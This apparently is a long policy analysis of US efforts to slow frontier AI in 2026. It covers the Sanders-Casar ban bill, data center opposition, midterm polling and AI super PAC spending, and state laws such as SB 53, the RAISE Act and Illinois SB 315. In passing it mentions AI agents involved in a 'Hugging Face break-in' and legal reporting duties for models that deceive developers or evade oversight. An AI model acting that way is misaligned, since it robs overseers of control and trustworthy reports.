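The most ambitious demand is the bill that Sanders and Casar announced on September 3. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a new agency had rules in place, and direct the United States to seek international agreements (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Violators could face 20 years in prison. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

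Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* resembles Plan A but is stricter, because it defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A permanent ban on such systems would rule out the safety research that Plan A assigns to them, so the bill is closer to Lifland's Plan S.

| Demand | What it would slow | Nearest tier | What is missing |
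|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's ban and pause | All advanced AI in the US, and elsewhere by agreement | Plan S | A partner abroad and a way to verify compliance |
| The 2025 superintelligence statement | Superintelligence, until two conditions are met | Plan A or S | Any means of enforcement |
| Federal data center moratorium with an export ban | Growth of computing power | Parts of Plan B | Limits on training and a safety program to use the time |
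| Sanders's letter to three companies | Their development of stronger models | Plan C, if the leader stops for at least a month | Any penalty for refusing |
| Humans First's approval requirement | Deployment of dangerous models | Below C+, unless reviews also hold up development by two months | Control of training |
| State and local data center moratoria | Construction in one place | None | A limit that applies wherever companies build |

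When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, it had no number, committee or list of co-sponsors, according to Forkast. No government has adopted any of the demands in the upper half of the table, which would do the most to slow AI, but governments have adopted the last demand in the table many times.

### Support for a slowdown, or smaller bargains

The best argument that this anger can become support for a slowdown is how fast the demand for data center moratoriums has spread. Sanders was the first member of Congress to back one, in late 2025, and most Democrats who were asked rejected the idea. By August 2026 candidates across the political spectrum wanted state-level pauses on data centers, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Sanders is now trying to build similar support for a pause on AI itself. The Rundown's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal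 to Fox News* reported that on September 1 he made the case for a worldwide pause to Fox News readers, along with complaints about jobs, electricity bills and children's mental health. He also called a private briefing for senators of both parties, with Hinton among the speakers (The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* announced it for September 16). Voters who already distrust AI companies need little persuading that those companies might lose control of what they build.

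But so far, support for the pause has not spread along with the moratoria. The same Axios report found that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding the idea. Politicians can also address some of the concerns of data center opponents without slowing AI. DeSantis proposed making technology companies pay for the electricity costs they cause. Hawley and Warner wrote a bill to track jobs lost to AI, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, drafted one to protect children and creators, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Elizabeth Warren, Marsha Blackburn Headline VPA Bipartisan Event*. Each of these would be much easier for a politician than a fight over frontier AI. Understanding AI also warns that residents may lose interest once they have defeated the project in their own neighborhood.

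The record up to October favors this second view. Officials accepted some economic cost to protect water supplies and household budgets, but none accepted a comparable cost to make a company stop training AI models. The backlash could still matter in a crisis, because people who have organized against a data center already know their allies and their legislators. But to produce a slowdown, someone would have to persuade them that the AI being developed there is a more serious threat than higher electricity bills.

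Party loyalty could make that harder. After Amodei's September essay, Doescher wrote in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (2026) that Democrats had "marched in lockstep" behind the leaders of the frontier AI companies. This links a slowdown to Democrats and AI leaders, two groups that Bannon's audience already distrusts. Democrats gained another reason to claim the issue in November, when candidates with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Republicans could respond by copying those positions, as Abbott had begun to do, or by defending the industry as Trump does.

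## How AI counted in the 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. By December 1 they held at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 seats in the Senate to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also took six governorships from Republicans, which gave them 30, their first majority of governors since 2011. President Trump had championed data centers and many Democrats had campaigned against them, so advocates of AI regulation quickly claimed the result as a victory for their cause. If politicians believe that their colleagues lost their seats because of AI, they may risk more to regulate it.

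### Texas, Ohio and Georgia

Democrats gained seven Senate seats, including those in Texas and Ohio, and took governorships in states including Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Iowa, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Data centers were a major issue in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

In Texas, state representative Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott, who had predicted a year earlier that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". Abbott later stopped new permits for data centers, but Hinojosa called this a pause "in name only" (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Public Citizen found that the state was indeed still issuing some permits, and Texas then shut down its automatic permit system. Hinojosa wants a moratorium on new data centers, an end to the industry's tax breaks, and a rule that developers pay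 the full cost of their electricity, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*.

But Texans had other reasons to vote against Republicans. About eight in ten said inflation had caused their families severe or moderate hardship, and most of them backed James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate race (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026, *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*). Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks Abbott might have done better by restricting data centers earlier. But he found it hard to say that Abbott would have won, even though that claim would help his organization.

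The evidence from Ohio is somewhat stronger. Former senator Sherrod Brown defeated the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, after a campaign in which opponents attacked Husted for supporting tax breaks for data center developers. Environmental groups credited the issue with Brown's victory, but they have an interest in saying so. Better evidence comes from the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee, which had warned months before the vote that data centers were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

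In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governorship after taking a hard line on data centers, and Senator Jon Ossoff won re-election decisively. Ossoff was unusual in raising the risk of human extinction. On election night he accused "tech titans" of building bunkers while they warned that their own AI might cause it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

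Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had also become more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, but he won and Abbott lost. Their parties explain the different outcomes better than their positions on data centers do.

### Why the polls range from 56 percent to 1 percent

Polls seem to disagree widely about how much AI mattered to voters. In CNN's exit poll, 23 percent called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them "a major factor", which together make up the 56 percent that NBC reported. But when Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked what drove people's votes, AI came last with 1 percent. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave that figure in a webinar covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

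CNN's and NBC's figures count as one piece of evidence because they are the same result (23 and 33 make 56). The polling firm SSRS interviewed about 80,000 voters for a group of news organizations that included both networks (AP, 2026).

Most of the gap between 56 percent and 1 percent comes from the difference between the questions. The exit poll named data centers and let voters call as many issues crucial as they liked. Cygnal's figure counts only the main issue that drove each vote. A voter who is angry about a data center but angrier about the price of food belongs to both the 56 percent who called data centers important and the 99 percent who named something other than AI.

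Two more surveys fit this pattern. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), registered voters rated 16 issues one by one. The pollster J.L. Partners counted which issue each voter picked, according to Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump’s 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026).

| Survey | What voters did | Result for AI or data centers | Leading issues | Source |
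|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRS, October 19–November 3 | Rated each factor | 23% crucial, 33% major | Corruption and the cost of living, each crucial for about half | AP; Nazzaro and Frazin |
| Pew, published October 8 | Rated each of 16 issues | 44% very important, eleventh place | The economy, 84% | Pew Research Center |
| J.L. Partners, election day | Picked an issue | 9% at most | The economy or cost of living, 33% | Yeni Şafak |
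| Cygnal, after the election | Named what drove their vote | 1%, last place | Not reported | Mills |

Voters ranked the issues in a similar order in all the surveys. In the SSRS survey, about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue facing the country, and three in ten named the state of democracy. About one in ten named immigration, and about the same share named healthcare. In Pew's list, AI came just below abortion and gun policy and just above climate policy, a high position for an issue that hardly featured in earlier elections. Among supporters of Democratic candidates, 54 percent called AI very important, compared with 34 percent among supporters of Republican candidates.

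Questions that name data centers can make them look more decisive than they were, especially after campaigns and outside groups had spent $173 million on general election advertisements about them. The tracking firm AdImpact found that almost all of the advertisements were negative. But a question that allows only one answer can hide AI's influence, because someone who blames a data center for her electricity bill may well pick the cost of living.

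Campaigns have limited budgets and test their messages, so the $173 million spent on the advertising shows that many professionals expected attacks on data centers to win votes, though they may have been wrong about how many.

Neither type of question measures how many votes AI changed. Most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a new data center in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) presents the best evidence of an effect, an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. But the connection could run the other way, because voters who had already turned against Trump might have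 adopted his opponents' view of data centers.

The turnout figures also make it less likely that AI decided the result. J.L. Partners attributed ten points of the 15-point swing toward Democrats to who turned out, and five to people who switched sides. Hart (2026), in *Stayed Home, Switched, Walked Away*, put turnout's share lower, but still at more than half. He also cited a large survey by the research organization NORC, in which Trump voters who stayed home most often said that they disliked the candidates, thought their vote didn't matter or weren't interested in politics. Anger about AI could have contributed to any of these reasons, but there is no sign that it was a main cause.

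### The vote on data centers themselves

The local ballot measures are much clearer evidence, because people were voting only on data centers. Opponents of data centers won 40 of the 41 votes. By Mills's count, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or made room for construction. Some reports less precisely describe all 40 as restrictions that passed. The one loss for opponents was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that would have covered data centers and other developments.

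Some of the data center measures limited the size of a facility or required public hearings before approval, and others banned data centers completely (Javaid 2026, *From data centers to abortion, voters decided on a range of ballot*, NPR). One in Maine imposed a 180-day moratorium. Ohio, which already has more than 200 data centers, held 21 of the 41 votes. Opponents had also won all six local votes held earlier in the year, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

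Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes, which supports the idea that the opposition is bipartisan. But the places that voted don't represent the whole country, because measures usually reach the ballot where a project is planned or residents have already organized. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, warned against treating the results as a national mandate, since some regions want the investment.

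These town votes could have a larger effect on AI if governors follow them. Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoria that might affect about 45 percent of planned growth in US data center capacity. The day after the election, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell about 9 percent, while the chipmaker Nvidia lost 1.5 percent. AI shares had already been falling in October, so the election only partly explains these losses. But investors appear to have expected data centers to become harder to build, without expecting demand for chips to collapse.

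### Where the AI money went

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over how strictly to regulate AI. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants light federal rules in place of state laws. It said it raised $125 million in the second half of that year, HR NEWS reported. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. It works through one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. Its nonprofit arm can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors.

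Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. Its main committee had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). IBTimes Australia reports that Anthropic gave at least $20 million. Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to oppose state regulation.

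Leading the Future's first candidate advertisements, in December 2025, supported Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, and attacked Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who wrote the state's AI safety law. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) noted that the Gober advertisement did not mention AI directly and spoke of "promoting American technology investment". Even then, the industry's strategists seem to have doubted that AI itself would win votes.

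The Bores race was the most direct contest between the two networks. In the June Democratic primary in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores, who was known for his work on AI safety, lost despite the spending advantage. His defeat is the strongest evidence in the 2026 results against assuming that supporting AI safety wins elections.

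Leading the Future also lost financial support because of that victory. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only prominent Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again. By then both networks had largely pulled back. An analysis by The Intercept, summarized by HR NEWS, found that they had spent $50.7 million in primaries and put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races.

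NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future, with two races still undecided, and for ten of the 17 backed by Public First. Those totals don't show which cause was more popular, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. It did badly where the outcome was in doubt. Its Republican arm and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million trying to save Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Trump had carried the state by 18 points, but Graham lost with 46.5 percent of the vote (Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). Two Republican House candidates, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost after the group spent more than $500,000 supporting them.

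Public First's best results were among Democrats. It helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a major state AI law. It also supported several Republicans who lost, as UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reported. The national swing to Democrats therefore helped some of its candidates and hurt others, as it did with its opponents' candidates.

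Campaign spending didn't reliably win candidates' agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. But the group may need less from its allies than Public First does, since blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one.

Anthropic's contribution is some evidence of political will, because the company paid to help elect people who would regulate it. But the sacrifice was limited, since the money did not slow Anthropic's development and the rules it supports would bind its competitors too. Both networks were small by the standards of 2026. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, much of it on Republicans who lost.

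### What kind of mandate

Opposition to Trump and anger about prices explain most of the Democratic victory in Congress. In the SSRS survey, about four in ten voters said they wanted to express opposition to the president, and fewer than two in ten said they wanted to support him. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, dismissed attempts to call it an AI or data center election as "wish-casting". He is largely right about Congress, but his argument does not explain 40 victories in local votes on data centers.

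Those victories give state and local officials a mandate to restrict data centers. Politicians who welcome one locally also take a clear risk. In Pew's survey, 61 percent of voters disliked leaders who support data centers in their area, and 8 percent liked such leaders. The ratio was smaller among Republicans, but still about three to one against.

There is much less evidence of a mandate to control frontier AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that opposition to a local data center rose by 12 points in four months, to 61 percent, while views of AI's effect on the country did not change. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI also stayed at 68 percent. Annenberg finished its interviews on July 19, before most of the summer's break-ins became public, so its survey would have missed any later change.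 But in The Conversation's August survey, only 13 percent of respondents cited distrust of AI or its industry as a reason for opposing data centers, less than half the share who cited the environment.

Voters had a low opinion of AI. CNN reported that 57 percent thought it would mostly hurt society, while NDTV Profit reported that NBC's figure was two-thirds. CNN and NBC both used the SSRS survey, whose percentages changed as officials counted more votes, which may explain the difference. But voters were split on which party would handle AI better, which suggests that they did not elect Democrats in order to control it.

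Lau and colleagues still see a mandate to address AI policy, though they say its shape is unclear, and they rely mainly on the exit poll's 56 percent. Franzen's judgment that there was "no single Democratic AI mandate" fits the evidence better. Asked in Cygnal's second question which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. This suggests voters would accept action against an unpopular industry, and Congress could respond with hearings on electricity prices as easily as with limits on training.

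Politicians may still act as if voters had given them a stronger mandate than they did. Representative Greg Casar, co-author of the bill to ban superintelligence, called the result an "early tremor" of an AI earthquake in American politics. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, said that her party's "beat China" message had failed in the places that most needed it. One lobbyist's view of an election dominated by prices is weak evidence about how well that message works, but candidates who share her view will be less likely to use the argument against a slowdown.

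## State laws on frontier AI: passed, weakened and defeated

Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, two of the candidates at the center of campaign spending on AI in 2026, had each written a state law on frontier AI. Congress has passed no such law, so state laws are the best evidence of what American legislators are willing to impose on frontier developers.

Wiener's first attempt, California's SB 1047, was far stricter than anything a state has enacted since. It would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely, a duty that none of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains. It would also have placed duties on auditors and on the companies that supply computing power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, reports that even strong European supporters of AI safety would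 have found the bill too burdensome at the time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### What the enacted laws require

California, New York and Illinois have since passed milder laws. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes they list include a model evading its developer's control, so they cover misalignment as well as misuse.

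The table relies mainly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three. It also includes two California laws from 2026 on auditing AI.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start date | Can an official stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 | No |
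| New York RAISE Act | The same developers, if a model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Publish the same documents; report serious incidents within 72 hours; file an ownership statement and pay a fee | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 | No, but operating without a filed statement costs $1,000 a day |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same developers, if a model is developed, deployed or operating in Illinois | Publish the same documents; report serious incidents within 72 hours; hire an independent auditor every year; protect whistleblowers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 for ownership statements; January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits | No |
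| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No developer has to take part; AB 1405 sets standards for auditors | The state recognizes qualified assessors and keeps a register of AI auditors | None for a developer that declines an assessment | January 1, 2027 for SB 813 | No |

Lawyers disagree about when companies in Illinois must begin to report incidents. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives January 2028, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that most provisions take effect a year earlier.

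The number of models these laws cover is also uncertain. CSIS found only three models above the threshold in public estimates as of May 2026, all from xAI and OpenAI. Companies often keep their training figures private, so the real number may be higher. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 by 2027.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $3 million fine is at most 0.6 percent of the annual revenue of any company subject to the full duties. It is also less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

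The laws are most useful for making some of a company's own promises enforceable. The final text of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes and lets the attorney general seek a penalty if it does not. But the company writes the framework and can change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, and rules like these would have required Anthropic only to explain the change. A state may also be unable to enforce OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level, because that promise is in a different document from the one OpenAI wrote to comply with California's law.

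### How California and New York weakened their bills

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in 2025. That July, legislators added a requirement to hire independent evaluators, but it was not in the final text. They also dropped a clause under which the attorney general would have told the legislature if smaller developers were becoming dangerous. That clause would have answered part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

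In the weeks before the final vote, legislators also narrowed the duty to report incidents. San Francisco Public Press called the result "an exercise in post-disaster documentation", because a company would mostly have to report an incident only after it caused deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses. City & State New York (2025) attributed the changes in SB 53 to pressure from AI developers. The bill Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 still protected whistleblowers and gave the public a way to report incidents to the state's emergency services, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025).

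New York later copied the narrower reporting duty, which has one exception. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in was not harmful enough to qualify on other grounds, so under these definitions OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI.

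In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's, sponsored by Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original act prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required an annual independent audit, protected employees who reported dangers, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The deployment ban came closest to the ambition of SB 1047, since it could have kept a finished model off the market, although it would not have stopped a company from training one.

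After failing to defeat the bill in the legislature, technology groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) lists NetChoice and the American Innovators Network among the industry groups that opposed it. The American Innovators Network, which The American Prospect described as aligned with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also texted New Yorkers against the bill. In December, Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with an almost exact copy of SB 53, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. Her version removed key provisions that the industry opposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025).

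The sponsors accepted most of Hochul's changes but won a few provisions that go further than California's law. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, repeat violations carry higher penalties, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The final law has no deployment ban, no audit requirement and no employee protections of its own, and its maximum penalties are 90 percent lower than in the original bill.

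Hochul explained in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a fair criticism of a ban on "unreasonable risk", which a company might struggle to interpret, but it does not explain why she also cut the penalties and the employee protections. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes still celebrated a law passed "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". The lobbyists failed to stop the bill, but they got rid of the parts that would have cost their clients most.

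### Why Illinois kept its audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, which includes the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. The House passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, the Senate passed it almost unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. OpenAI endorsed it as one of the country's strongest frontier safety laws.

This is some evidence that companies and legislators would accept more in 2026 than a year earlier. But the audit will cost companies little before it begins in 2028, which may be only months before AI research is fully automated if Kokotajlo's median estimate is right. Uniform rules also suit a company that already has to comply in California and New York. OpenAI said the three states were creating "a de facto national framework", and a company that expects one has good reason to support a version it finds acceptable.

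The auditor will check whether a company has substantially complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified people at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience.

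California's two laws of 2026 could help supply them. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Its companion, SB 813, was weakened before it reached Newsom's desk. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) analyzed in July would have created a seven-member state commission to publish a minimum standard for compliance with state law and a higher one for companies that wanted to exceed it. AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

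*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the signed law as "a voluntary flexible framework" for recognizing independent assessors. McNerney, the bill's author, did not mention the commission or explain the change. Like the final law, the July version would not have made companies liable merely for missing a standard, so the bill was weakened less than the RAISE Act was.

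### Utah, Colorado and the bills that stalled

In Utah, the main opposition came from the White House. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who once worked at Google, introduced HB 286, which resembled California's law. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Large developers with popular chatbots that children were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would have allowed whistleblowers to sue. A House committee approved it without dissent.

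On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and called it "an unfixable bill". The bill then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The administration had said that it would not target state laws protecting children, and HB 286 would not have delayed any model. Utah's senators would have had to fight a president of their own party to pass it, and they were unwilling to do so.

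After defying the White House on frontier AI regulation, Fiefia ran for the state Senate against a sitting Republican and won the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. The result suggests that a Republican legislator can defy the White House on this subject and still win a primary. It does not prove that Utah Republicans want to regulate frontier AI, because primary voters weigh many issues.

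Colorado retreated from a different kind of AI law. In 2024 it became the first state to regulate algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Businesses called the act unworkable, and Governor Jared Polis had doubts about it when he signed it. The legislature delayed the act and then replaced it with SB 189, which passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to Colorado Politics' *AI’s rapid growth spurs regulatory reaction in Colorado* (2026).

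The new law relies mainly on disclosure. Developers must tell the businesses that buy their systems about the systems' intended uses and known limits. People who receive an adverse decision can ask for an explanation, correct their data and request a human review. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the original act, and Polis signed its replacement on May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*). The new law may still protect job applicants, but neither version could have slowed the training of frontier models.

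Federal pressure seems to have changed the subjects of state AI laws more than their number. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states passing them fell from 39 to 29, though ten of the states that had passed none were still in session. Lawmakers moved toward child safety, data centers and consumer protection. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had told officials not to seek to override state rules on child safety or data centers. Some Republican leaders cited the order when blocking other bills, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026).

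Industry pressure did not always work either. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law even though the trade group had asked him to veto it. Legislators and governors can resist both the industry and the White House, but they have done so for rules that do not limit the pace of frontier development.

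Two more frontier bills were still pending when CSIS completed its analysis in June. Michigan's HB 4668 would require audits, but CSIS described it as far from final approval and thought legislators might drop the audit requirement, as they had in California. Massachusetts's S. 2630 is closer to SB 53 and leaves audits optional. Both states' two-year legislative sessions end around the new year, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then in 2027. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether Fiefia would bring a frontier bill to the Utah Senate in 2027.

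### What disclosure can do for a safety team

None of the enacted laws requires a developer to delay a model, but they could still help the small safety team in Plan D. All three frontier laws require large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's law also requires them to describe how they handle the danger of a model getting around oversight. The team can ask for staff, computing power and access to the newest models on the ground that the company needs them to meet these requirements.

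The laws also give the team some protection. California and Illinois forbid retaliation against employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. The ban on misleading statements could give the company's lawyers a reason to support the team if executives want to announce that a catastrophic risk is under control but the team's tests suggest otherwise.

Under Plan C, the leading company has to decide whether it can risk waiting, and information about its rivals could affect that decision. Published frameworks and audits would make it easier to check, for instance, whether rivals are protected well enough for Anthropic's duty to delay to apply. They would reveal much less about how far behind those rivals are, which the leader also needs to know before it uses its lead for safety work.

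There are good reasons to expect only limited effects from the laws that passed. New York's legislature declared in the RAISE Act that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks. CSIS found that the modest bills, which mirror what companies already do, became law while the most demanding ones failed. It calls the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator". Much of the information the laws require from companies will also stay out of public view. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details, and New York exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its freedom of information law.

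The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing today's testing methods into a statute, but a weaker one against the deployment ban that Hochul removed, which set a limit on harm and let the company choose its methods. Legislators could have clarified that limit instead of deleting it.

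The laws are therefore more useful as sources of information than as evidence of political will, since legislators asked companies for little that would slow them down. Legislators may ask for more once the reports arrive. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, and from 2027 New York's new office can require additional reports on its own authority. But a legislature would have to pass a new law before any state official could order a company to wait, and Congress could override the state laws before that happens.

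## Congress and the fight over overriding state AI laws

Congress can override state laws on most matters that affect interstate commerce, a power called preemption. Technology trade groups and the White House wanted it to preempt state AI laws throughout 2025 and 2026, but it had not done so by early December 2026. The dispute is useful evidence of political will because lawmakers who wanted to override state rules eventually had to offer federal rules in return, and the rules they offered became more demanding as successive attempts failed.

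### Moratorium, ceiling and floor

Congress could override state AI laws with a moratorium, a ceiling or a floor, and each would affect Illinois's law requiring annual audits of frontier developers differently. Under a moratorium, Illinois could not enforce the law for a set number of years, even if Congress put nothing in its place. The ten-year ban that the Senate rejected in July 2025 was a moratorium. Under a ceiling, federal rules would replace the Illinois law, and the state could not require more. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would set a ceiling for rules on catastrophic risk. A floor would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so Illinois could keep its audits if Congress required less. Federal minimum wage law works this way. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, now wants to change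 its ceiling to a floor.

Companies prefer a ceiling because it gives them one set of rules, whereas under a floor they must still follow any stricter state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. Most of that is tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on assumptions it chose itself. The estimate covers state AI laws in general. The few that address frontier models apply to a handful of very large companies and probably account for little of the cost.

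### Two attempts that offered nothing in return

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the push for a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Republicans put a version of it into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes how a later Republican bill tried to overcome the resistance by adding protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech. This suggests that many senators objected to losing state protections without getting anything in return. The vote shows that almost no senator would defend a moratorium on its own, but it shows little about how strictly those 99 senators would regulate AI themselves.

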